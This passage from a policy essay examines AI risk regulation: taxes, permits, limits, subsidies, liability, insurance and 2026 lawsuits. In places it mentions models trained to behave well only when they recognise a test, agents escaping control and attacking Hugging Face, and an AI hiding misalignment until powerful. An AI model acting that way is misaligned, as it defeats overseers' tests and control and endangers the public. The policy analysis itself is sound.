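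Even an accurate tax would leave the contest for the prize in place, and in Gan's model that contest causes more of the danger than the externality does. A government would have to weaken the contest separately, for example by making developers share the prize.

### What the government would measure

Nobody can measure misalignment the way they can measure fuel, so a government would have to tax something measurable that roughly tracks the danger. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) compare several options without recommending one over the others. They see three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to share out gains and losses, and to pay for oversight. Much of their paper concerns lost jobs and data centres' use of electricity and water.

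Computing power is an obvious thing to tax, because the most capable systems need a great deal of it. A tax would make training more expensive and might slow the race. But it would tax a safe system as much as a dangerous one that used the same amount of computing power, and it would make safety tests more expensive too. It would also reward developers for getting more capability out of each chip. If a new method halved the computation needed to reach a dangerous level of capability, the tax on reaching that level would also halve. American export rules have already had a similar effect. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer short of advanced chips, found ways to match leading models at a fraction of the computing cost.

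The tax's effect would also depend on its design. Faivre and Cen point out that companies could avoid a tax on rented computing power by building their own data centres. A tax that applied only to models above a certain size would encourage developers to keep their models just below that size.

AI companies charge customers by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. A token tax would fall on use, so it suits harms that grow as more firms rely on AI. It would raise the price of replacing a human official or manager with AI and might slow gradual disempowerment a little. However, it would not cover the training of new models, and Faivre and Cen warn that it could push companies towards building their own systems. It could also discourage developers from having a model write out its reasoning, which monitors such as AISI's check for signs of cheating.

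A fixed charge for each release would be simple to collect, but it would probably lead to fewer, larger releases. A company that replaced four small updates a year with one big one would pay a quarter as much, but each new system would differ more from the ones it already understood. The charge also would not apply to internal use.

Test results come closest to what the government cares about. Faivre and Cen consider lower taxes for systems that do well on public safety benchmarks, but expect some companies to pass the tests without reducing the underlying risk much. Suppose failing a test costs a developer $1 billion in tax, fixing the model properly would cost $500 million, and training it to behave well whenever it recognizes the test would cost $50 million. The developer would save the most money by training for the test, which would leave the model as dangerous as before and deprive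 the regulator of its best source of information. A carbon tax avoids this problem because being inspected does not by itself change how much coal a power station burns.

Faivre and Cen suggest taxes on unusually high profits for the risks of very large models, mainly to recover money from the firms that gain most. Such a tax might also reduce the danger by making winning the race less valuable, even though two equally profitable companies would pay the same however careful they were. In the earlier example from Polborn's model with two developers, a tax that took half of each developer's prize would lower the probability of catastrophe from 10.6 to about 5.7 per cent. Regulators would not have to estimate the risk of any particular model. The effect would be weaker if developers raced mainly for power or fame, which cannot be taxed.

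Some of these taxes might be worthwhile just for the revenue. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, put OpenAI's traffic at roughly 2.5 billion prompts a day and assume that an average prompt and its answer total 750 tokens. On those figures, a tax of ten cents per million tokens would raise about $68 million a year from OpenAI alone, while adding less than a hundredth of a cent to each exchange. For comparison, the 2026 US budget gave NIST, the federal standards agency, at least $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million for the centre that works on AI standards. A tax this small would hardly change anybody's behaviour, but it could pay for many inspectors. Congress can also pass tax laws with a simple majority under its budget rules, which Faivre and Cen count as a practical advantage over other kinds of AI regulation.

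### Permits that reward efficiency

Bornstein and Bedi want to give AI companies tradable permits for computation, modelled on carbon markets, to save energy and help smaller companies and universities compete. In the carbon markets they describe, a regulator often gives each company free permits in proportion to its output, using a benchmark for how much pollution each unit of output should cause. Companies that pollute less than the benchmark can sell their spare permits to companies that pollute more and have to buy extra.

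The scheme puts a price on wasted computation, not on misalignment, so it can penalize companies for safety measures. Suppose the benchmark allows 1,000 units of computation for a given amount of work. Two companies' models each need 800, but one company also runs a second AI system to monitor the first, which takes another 300. That company has to buy 100 permits, while its rival can sell 200. A regulator could exempt monitoring, but companies would then have reason to classify as much of their computation as possible as monitoring.

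Bornstein and Bedi worry about a handful of companies controlling very powerful systems, and they argue that their scheme would indirectly make AI safer. Their concern is reasonable, but if efficient methods let many more developers build dangerous AI, the world would move closer to the situation Bergal feared. Whether more competitors would make a race safer also depends on which of the earlier models is right.

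Another idea in the same paper addresses misalignment more directly. A company would pay a deposit and get it back with interest after a set period if its model had caused no safety issues. This would cost a safe developer much less than a tax, and the regulator would not have to estimate the risk in advance. The refund would depend on how the model behaved, while Tan's deposit depended on a certificate. Deposits can encourage companies to prevent moderate accidents. They work less well for slow harms that appear after the refund, and for a catastrophe so severe that no government remains to keep the deposit.

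### When a limit is better than a price

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked whether a regulator should tax pollution or limit it. If the regulator knew exactly what it would cost companies to pollute less, either method could give the same result. Otherwise, a tax fixes the price but leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, whereas a limit fixes the amount but leaves the cost uncertain. In the simplest version of his model, the advantage of a tax over a limit is

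σ²(*c* − *b*)/2*c*²,

where σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about costs, *c* is how quickly each further reduction becomes more expensive, and *b* is how quickly each further unit of pollution becomes more harmful. A tax is better when *c* is larger than *b*, and a limit is better when *b* is larger.

For carbon dioxide, *b* is small over any one year, because the next tonne does about as much harm as the last. If the tax is set wrong, emissions will be somewhat too high or too low, and the government can adjust the tax later. The situation is very different near a known threshold for catastrophe.

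Suppose regulators know that AI becomes catastrophic at level 50 and want developers to stop at 40. They believe each further level is worth $10 billion to a developer, so they tax each one at $12 billion. If each level is actually worth $15 billion, the developer pays the tax and goes past 50. A limit at 40 would have prevented this. If that limit was stricter than necessary, it would have cost about $150 billion in forgone value, which is tiny compared with the $8,000 trillion cost of a catastrophe.

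The argument changes if nobody knows where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, each level adds one percentage point of risk, or $80 trillion in expected harm. Because this figure is the same at every level, *b* is zero and a tax is better than a limit under Weitzman's formula. But a tax of $80 trillion per level would stop every developer, as a limit would. The choice between a tax and a limit matters mainly when the risk is small enough that some companies could pay the tax.

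Even then, a tax selects developers in the wrong way, because it lets through whoever values the release most. This works well for carbon, since a hospital that badly needs fuel can buy it while a less important user cuts back. But in an AI race, the developer willing to pay most may be the most optimistic about the risk or the keenest to win. Faivre and Cen also warn that companies may treat a tax as permission to continue, which they find especially worrying when the harm is irreversible.

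Firm limits therefore seem sensible for training and deploying systems that might cause a catastrophe on their own, and taxes for harms that build up through widespread use. The waiting period Amodei proposed is a firm limit, since a company could not pay to shorten it. A safety standard is another, although it only helps if regulators can tell whether a system meets it.

### Letting the rules change as people learn

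In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how quickly industries should adopt a technology whose dangers become clearer with time. They find that adoption should be gradual and should usually speed up as society learns more. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason for slower adoption. Companies adopt too quickly when they do not bear all of the damage. A rule that treats every industry alike helps, but generally does not achieve the best outcome.

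This suggests a tax that starts high and falls as evidence of safety accumulates. In the earlier example, a standard training method is probably safe but has a 10 per cent chance of leaving each release with a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. The right tax on the first release would be $8 trillion. After 500 releases without a catastrophe, it would be about $58 billion. But no company would have made those releases at such prices, so the evidence would never have appeared. Regulators would need to learn in safer ways, such as from contained experiments or from use in industries where people could easily switch the system off.

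Testing alone may not be enough either. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, 2023) models a new algorithm whose harm to outsiders is uncertain. In this model, neither compulsory testing nor a requirement for official approval produces the best result. If testing is cheap, combining compulsory tests with liability for harm comes close, even when developers cannot pay for all the damage. This makes sense because a company that only has to pass a test has no financial reason to be safer than the test demands.

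### Paying developers to be careful

Instead of taxing risk, a government could subsidize safety work. This is easier politically, since companies rarely oppose subsidies. But the subsidy would have to cover almost the whole cost of the work. Suppose a $100 million research project would reduce the risk of a release from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred thousand. Society's expected gain would be $720 billion. The owners, who value their own loss at $10 billion, would have an expected gain of $900,000. Even if the government paid 99 per cent of the cost, the remaining $1 million would be more than the project was worth to them.

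In such a case the government may as well pay for the whole project and require the company to publish the results so that its rivals can use them. Public money would do the most good on problems that customers don't notice, since companies already have commercial reasons to work on the others.

Subsidies for AI testing could fail in the same way as many carbon offsets. Companies buy offset credits to pay for emission cuts elsewhere, such as protecting a forest that somebody would otherwise have felled. Fernández Salguero reports an analysis of projects covering nearly a billion tonnes of credits, which found that less than 16 per cent of the credits represented real reductions. Many of the projects would have gone ahead without the money. A developer could similarly claim a subsidy for tests that it was going to run anyway, and an official would find this hard to prove.

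Subsidies also don't discourage deployment. By making safety cheaper, they could speed up the race, as stricter safety requirements do in Gan's model. They would probably work best alongside a limit on how fast developers may proceed.

### If developers move abroad

If only one country taxes AI, developers may train their models somewhere else. Carbon markets face the same problem, and Bornstein and Bedi note that many of these markets give companies free permits to keep them from leaving. If a tenth of a country's polluters move abroad and keep emitting as much as before, the other nine-tenths still reduce their emissions. But if the most reckless AI developer moves abroad, the world may be no safer than it was without the tax, and it could be less safe if the new host country supervises the developer less closely.

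Faivre and Cen suggest that taxes on consumption are harder to avoid, because a company can move its data centres more easily than its customers. A developer in a tax haven would still owe tax on what it sold in the United States or Europe. But a tax on sales would not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

Nordhaus proposes a climate club of countries that agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. By his calculations, a fairly low tariff would persuade most countries to join if the carbon price were no more than $50 a tonne. An AI club could refuse to buy AI services from developers outside its rules or to sell them advanced chips. The threat to stop buying would be credible, like Montreal's trade ban, because it would protect members' own companies from unregulated competitors. But withholding chips would cost chip makers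 some of their sales.

A club would have more trouble with a large country that could make its own chips and had a big enough market at home. Barrett also points out that threats become less believable as they get more severe, and that a punishment other countries see as unfair may start a trade war. Open-weight models would be the hardest to control at any border, because anyone can download and run them and there may be no sale or shipment to tax or stop.

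## Liability and insurance

To tax AI risk, a government must estimate how dangerous a release is before anyone knows whether it will do harm. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes, leaves that estimate to the developer. If a company would have to pay for a $10 billion accident and puts its probability at 1 per cent, the release adds $100 million to the company's expected costs, just as it would under a correct Pigouvian tax. If the company knows a way to halve the risk for less than $50 million, it has a reason to use it, even if no official knows the method exists.

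Some people close to the US government want to rely mainly on liability. When several AI companies backed a slowdown in September 2026, David Sacks told them to stop pretending that they needed "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, which reported the remark, is unsympathetic to Sacks but agrees that liability is a key issue. It describes the rise of Big Tech as a quarter-century of externalities that nobody properly accounted for.

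The developer's estimate may be wrong. A company that mistakes a 1 per cent risk for a 0.1 per cent risk counts only $10 million in expected damages, and liability corrects the mistake only after an accident.

### Holding developers accountable afterwards

In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, holding polluters accountable afterwards depends on the damage building up slowly and on little harm resulting if a few of them escape.

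A court order to stop polluting helps only if the harm is slow enough for the court to act before it is complete. But the prospect of paying damages can deter even sudden harm. A plane crash takes seconds, yet liability gives airlines a reason to maintain their planes for years beforehand. This deterrence requires that victims, courts and a company with money all still exist after the accident.

| How AI risks might add up | Could a court act in time, or collect afterwards? | Is it tolerable if a few escape? |
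|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | There is time, but a firm that replaces workers with AI breaks no law | Yes |
| Slow erosion, then a sudden trigger | Probably for the earlier harms, perhaps not for the collapse | Only for the earlier harms |
| Many gambles, each of which could be fatal | Only if courts and a solvent developer survive | No |
| A hidden limit that the most reckless developer crosses | Only if courts and a solvent developer survive | No, if the most reckless developer is among them |
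| Failures that spread between AI systems | Often, if records reveal where the failure began | Usually, if other systems resist the spread |

Gradual disempowerment is the only scenario that clearly meets both of Bostrom's conditions, and it is also the one where a lawsuit is hardest to imagine. A court cannot award damages for people's loss of influence over a growing economy. Judges and legislators might also depend on AI by then, which would weaken the courts and legislatures that are supposed to correct the problem.

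### Companies that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full the damages it might owe, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), and they depend partly on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company owes damages for the harm it causes even if it was careful, whereas under negligence it owes them only if it failed to take reasonable care.

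Suppose an AI company has $10 billion, and its system has a 2 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. Precautions that cost $150 million would halve the risk, which would save society an expected $1 billion. Under strict liability, the company can lose no more than its $10 billion, so the precautions reduce its expected loss by only $100 million, and it doesn't take them. Under negligence, taking the precautions frees the company from liability, which saves it an expected $200 million, so it takes them. A company with less than $7.5 billion would skip the precautions under either rule.

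Negligence has its own weakness, because a court must decide what reasonable care would have been. For this reason, a growing number of legal scholars want strict liability for all AI harms, according to *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026). It is hard to say how a self-driving car was negligent, or to prove that a neural network with billions of parameters is defective. The article argues against applying strict liability across the board. Shavell's result partly supports that position, at least where a company could not pay in full and courts have a usable standard of care.

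The largest AI companies could pay for very large accidents. Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion when it went public, 13 times the cost of the accident in the example, though a company's shares would lose much of their value after it caused such an accident. But the earlier examples valued all human lives at $8,000 trillion, about 6,000 times Anthropic's value. Smaller developers could pay far less, and a rich company might move its most dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets.

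Tan accepts that nobody could sue after a catastrophe that kills everyone, but argues that liability still deters developers beforehand, because they cannot know whether a misaligned system would cause a disaster that people survive. This is true, but the deterrent comes only from survivable disasters, so it weakens as those become a smaller share of the danger.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way to hold developers financially responsible for the risk of catastrophes so severe that no court would survive them. When an AI system causes moderate harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would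 drop that requirement because the aim is to make the developer pay for the risk it imposed.

Suppose a release has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $100 million accident and a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone. The expected harm is $1 million from the accident and $8 million from the catastrophe. The court can collect only after the accident, which happens in one case out of 100, so it has to charge 100 times $8 million, or $800 million, on top of the $100 million in compensation. Before the release, the company then expects to pay 1 per cent of $900 million, or $9 million, which equals the total expected harm.

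| Chance that the release kills everyone | Punitive damages after the accident | Ratio to compensation |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | $800 million | 8 to 1 |
| One in a million | $800 billion | 8,000 to 1 |
| One in ten thousand | $80 trillion | 800,000 to 1 |

In the lower two rows, companies again could not pay the damages. Weil also proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, but no insurer could pay $80 trillion either.

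US Supreme Court rulings are another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, so only the damages in the top row would be safe. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not parties to the case. The damages Weil proposes would be almost entirely for risks to such people. A legislature could perhaps avoid part of this problem by writing the charge into a statute.

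The proposal also requires a jury to estimate the risk, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary. If the jury decided the risk had been one in a million rather than one in a billion, the company would owe a thousand times as much. The jury would at least know more than a tax authority does before a release, because it could see what the system did and what the company's engineers wrote to each other about it.

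A developer could also reduce its bill without making anyone much safer. If a filter cut the chance of the moderate accident to 0.1 per cent but did nothing about the catastrophe, the developer's expected payment would fall from $9 million to $900,000. Weil would make punitive damages depend on how much the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. This is right in principle, but the jury would have to estimate that reduction as well.

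The most practical objection may be that developers can only be held liable for near misses that become known. According to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If each incident could cost $800 million, developers would have a much stronger reason to hide them or avoid looking for them. Weil's scheme would therefore need compulsory reporting, with penalties for concealment larger than the damages a company could avoid by hiding an incident.

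Other critics doubt the whole approach. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* accepts that most supporters of AI liability are sincere, but is sceptical that liability would start a "race to the top" on safety, as they hope. But it also gives evidence that courts can deal with software. Snap, a social media company, faced liability for a "speed filter" that displayed how fast a user was moving and led to serious car accidents.

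### Harm with many contributors

Someone who sues for damages normally has to prove that the particular defendant caused the harm, but courts have sometimes relaxed this rule. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women with cancer sued over the drug DES, which their mothers had taken during pregnancy. Many companies had made the drug, and decades later the women could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken. California's Supreme Court let them sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug and made each company liable in proportion to its sales.

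Under this market-share liability, each company pays roughly what it should over many cases. A company with a tenth of the sales pays a tenth of the damages every time, instead of paying in full in a tenth of the cases. This works because the pills were all alike, but AI models differ. In the earlier example based on Gray Swan's tests, the model with 95 per cent of the market did only about a fifth of the cheating. Its developer would still pay 95 per cent of the damages, and the careless developer with the other 5 per cent of the market would pay only 5 per cent.

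It would also give the careless developer little reason to improve. If that developer prevented $100 million of harm, it would save only $5 million, because the other developer would have paid for the rest. A court could weight the shares by how often each model misbehaves, but it would need the kind of measurement regulators lack.

Climate lawsuits raise a harder version of the problem, because every large emitter contributes to every flood. In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, sued the German energy company RWE. He lives in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, below a lake that has grown as a glacier melts. He asked RWE to pay roughly €17,000 towards flood protection, about half a per cent of the cost, to match its estimated share of the world's industrial emissions.

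In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the claim. It accepted expert evidence that the chance of a flood reaching the claimant's house within 30 years was about 1 per cent, and considered this too low. But the court also held that a major emitter can in principle be liable for its share of climate damage, even if the damage is on another continent and many others contributed to it.

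That principle would help people who suffer from accumulated AI harms, since "everyone else was doing it too" would not be a complete defence. It applies to major contributors, so it might cover the companies that make AI models but not the thousands of firms that adopt them. The reason for the dismissal is less encouraging, because a court that looked mainly at probability would treat a 1 per cent chance of flooding one house the same as a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

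Two other climate cases point to further obstacles. The Alaskan village of Kivalina sued more than 20 energy companies over the cost of moving away from an eroding coast. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2012, holding that Congress had already addressed emissions in the Clean Air Act. A federal AI law, even a weak one, could similarly end some lawsuits. In the Netherlands, an appeals court held in 2024 that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but refused to order a specific percentage cut, because it found no agreed standard for a single company. Courts could face the same problem in AI cases, since there is no agreed standard for misalignment.

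Courts can also hold each of several wrongdoers liable for all of a harm they caused together, and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. Victims can then collect from whoever has money. If a start-up's agent spread a damaging habit to a large company's agents, the large company might have to pay for all the harm. That seems unfair, but it would give rich developers a strong reason to check which systems theirs work with.

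### What insurers can add

Insurance makes a company pay today for a possible future loss. The overconfident company that put its risk at 0.1 per cent would learn of its error if an insurer put the risk at 1 per cent and charged at least $100 million for cover. An insurer can also demand precautions, inspect the company, or refuse to insure it.

Insurance can make a company less careful because somebody else will pay for an accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect. Trout argues that insurers have the most potential to reduce the risk of rare, very large accidents that hurt people other than customers. Customers already punish a company whose product works badly, so insurers have less to add in those cases. Trout has since joined the Artificial Intelligence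 Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, which did not fund the paper.

Car insurance is an example of insurers protecting outsiders. Nearly every US state requires drivers to insure against the harm they do to others. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that insurers therefore fund an institute that rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, who did not choose the car. The article proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance for the same reason. It criticizes the alternative of private verifiers, none of whom would lose money if an AI system they had approved did harm.

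Insurance has a mixed record elsewhere. Trout notes that some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information. Underpricing is likely when nobody knows the true risk, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse. If three insurers put the chance of a $10 billion accident at 0.5, 1 and 2 per cent, the most optimistic can win the business by offering cover for a little over $50 million, even if 1 per cent is correct.

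Many insurers have responded to AI by withdrawing coverage. Since January 2026, the standard policy forms that Verisk supplies to American insurers have included optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes major insurers starting to exclude AI risks while start-ups and a few specialists try to fill the gap. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to support the insurance market so that it speeds up AI adoption. But slower adoption has some safety benefit, because it gives people time to discover flaws before everyone depends on the same system.

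Shared flaws are one reason for insurers to be nervous. Suppose an insurer had to pay $10 million for each failure in the earlier example of 1,000 systems, which would average $100 million a year. It would almost never owe more than $250 million in a year if the failures were independent, but it would owe $10 billion in one year out of 100 if all the systems shared one flaw.

In November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that all insurers combined might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four nonprofits against the leading AI companies.

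AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), which Weil co-wrote, proposes catastrophe bonds because financial markets hold more money than insurers do. Investors in these bonds receive a high rate of interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. If they demanded an extra 2 per cent interest on a one-year AI bond, this would suggest that they put the chance of the disaster at no more than about 2 per cent, giving regulators a rough market estimate of the risk. The estimate would not cover extinction, because investors have no financial reason to worry about losing money in a disaster that kills everyone.

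Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests starting with estimates. The US government already requires insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The exercise would be cheap, and even widely varying estimates would be useful because they would show which disagreements matter most.

### The nuclear precedent

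When nuclear power began, private insurers were also unwilling to cover the worst accidents, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Under the current version, an American nuclear operator must buy $500 million of private insurance for each large plant. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, whoever was to blame. This makes roughly $16 billion available. Operators are not liable beyond that amount, and Congress would decide what to do about any further losses.

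Victims of a nuclear accident can get compensation more easily because the operator is responsible even if a supplier made the mistake, and because the operator gives up most legal defences in a serious accident. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, insurers paid claims without a long argument about who was at fault. In exchange, the law caps the operator's liability. The 2011 Fukushima disaster cost Japan roughly $200 billion, more than ten times the American cap, so an operator in the United States would bear only a small part of such a loss.

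An AI version would have the same weakness on a larger scale, since $16 billion is one five-hundred-thousandth of $8,000 trillion. Besides carrying insurance, a nuclear plant needs a licence to operate, and federal inspectors can shut it down. Congress could cap the damages partly because it did not rely on lawsuits alone to keep plants safe.

The contributions from other operators may be the most useful part of the scheme, because they give each company a financial interest in its competitors' safety. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes something similar for AI. Frontier developers would be both the owners and the customers of a mutual insurer, which would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pay for shared safety research. The paper argues that ordinary lawsuits will not be enough, because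 courts are slow and lack expertise, and most cases end in settlements between lawyers without a proper investigation.

People used insurance to reduce risk long before nuclear power. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes Philadelphia in the 1700s, where closely packed wooden houses often burned down and careless owners did not bear the full cost when a fire spread. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance mutual, which encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment.

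Suppose five AI developers each put $20 billion into a mutual insurer, and one of them wants to release a system with a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that uses up the whole fund. That developer's expected loss is $200 million, but the other four together expect to lose $800 million. The mutual therefore shifts part of the harm from outsiders to competitors, who are much better placed to object because they have the expertise to examine the system and could refuse to cover it until the developer made it safer.

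Competitors may object for the wrong reasons, though. They could use a safety standard to hold back a rival or keep out a newcomer. They might also agree on lax standards, since strict ones cost all of them money. The mutual could lose at most $100 billion, so its members would have no extra financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

Trout argues in an earlier paper that a suitable mutual is unlikely to form unless the law requires insurance. The requirement should cover catastrophic risks rather than routine ones, and developers should not be able to satisfy it with a "captive", an insurer owned by the only company it covers. That seems right, because the most reckless developer would have the least reason to join voluntarily and submit to inspection.

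### The lawsuits of 2026

Courts may shape the rules before legislators do. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also argues that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments, a cost that is essentially an externality.

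The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it is working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces. Even if this is true, it may not be a good defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, a tugboat company lost barges in a storm that its crews could have heard about by radio. Few tugs carried working radios at the time, but the court held the company liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If courts judged AI companies only by what their competitors do, all of them could be careless without being held liable.

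Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If a court instead found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each customer as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and is asking for court orders to change its conduct. Those orders might matter more than the fines, because they would apply to the testing itself.

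Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They want a judge to stop these companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The practices they call unlawful include developing artificial general intelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*). By 13 November no company had filed a response and no court had ruled.

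This lawsuit seeks a ban rather than compensation. A judge may well hesitate to halt a whole industry under an unfair competition law. But an order binding all the defendants would have an advantage over damages, because it would work like the common rule in Gan's model, except that developers in other countries could continue.

The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Sam Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. These statements are relevant evidence, since a company that knows about a danger has less excuse for ignoring it. But executives may learn to say less, because a developer that never investigated or discussed catastrophic risk would be harder to sue in this way.

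Companies that agree to slow down together can also be sued. In September 2026, an antitrust lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which might harm their paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The same companies therefore face claims both for going too fast and for agreeing to slow down. Legislation could remove this conflict by requiring the slowdown or by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law.

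### State and European law

Rubenstein argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026) that unless Congress acts on AI, American states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect people. Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, mostly requiring transparency. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, the first state to do so according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

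The penalties are small compared with a large AI company's revenue. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). If obeying the law delayed its sales by one day, that would affect about $185 million in revenue, so a company that considered only the fine would pay it rather than accept the delay.

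That comparison is a little unfair to the law, because the fine is for failing to publish or report, and victims can still sue for harm under ordinary rules. The reports could make those lawsuits more effective. A court could compare what the company did with what it promised in its published framework, and an audit creates evidence before anything goes wrong. Compulsory incident reports would also reveal the near misses that Weil's proposal depends on. But the fine would have to be much larger than $1 million to deter a company from hiding an incident if disclosure could cost it hundreds of millions.

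The European Union has concentrated more on compensation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. They still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. This removes much of the "black box" problem that leads some scholars to favour strict liability for everything.

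The directive is less suited to catastrophic risk. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. In most cases a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That might often be true of hidden misalignment, which current tests miss, and the developer would then pay nothing.

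A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for people and businesses to win negligence claims against companies. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses harmed by AI must therefore rely on the law of each member state, which gives developers a less consistent incentive to prevent harm.

### How much of the danger liability can reach

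Liability works best for an accident with a known source, victims who can sue, and damage that the developer or its insurers can afford. The attack on Hugging Face fits, and so might an accident that cost tens of billions of dollars. Bostrom's threshold, a halving of world output for ten years, would cost more than $500 trillion, several hundred times what Anthropic was worth when it went public.

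Even so, liability for ordinary accidents could lower the risk of a catastrophe if the same precautions prevent both. Monitoring that stops an agent from breaking into a website would probably also make it harder for a more capable agent to escape. If such precautions cut the risk of each release by 30 per cent, the total risk in the earlier example of 500 independent releases would fall from 39 to about 30 per cent. That would be a large benefit from rules aimed at ordinary accidents, but most of the risk would remain.

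Liability and insurance would help much less if the most dangerous systems cause no accidents before a catastrophe. If an AI hid its misalignment until it was powerful enough to achieve its goals, there would be no earlier harm to sue over and no claims for insurers to learn from. Its safety record would look excellent, and its developer's premiums might be falling when the danger was greatest. Regulators would have to identify such a system by examining it before deployment, because the first harm it caused could be the catastrophe.
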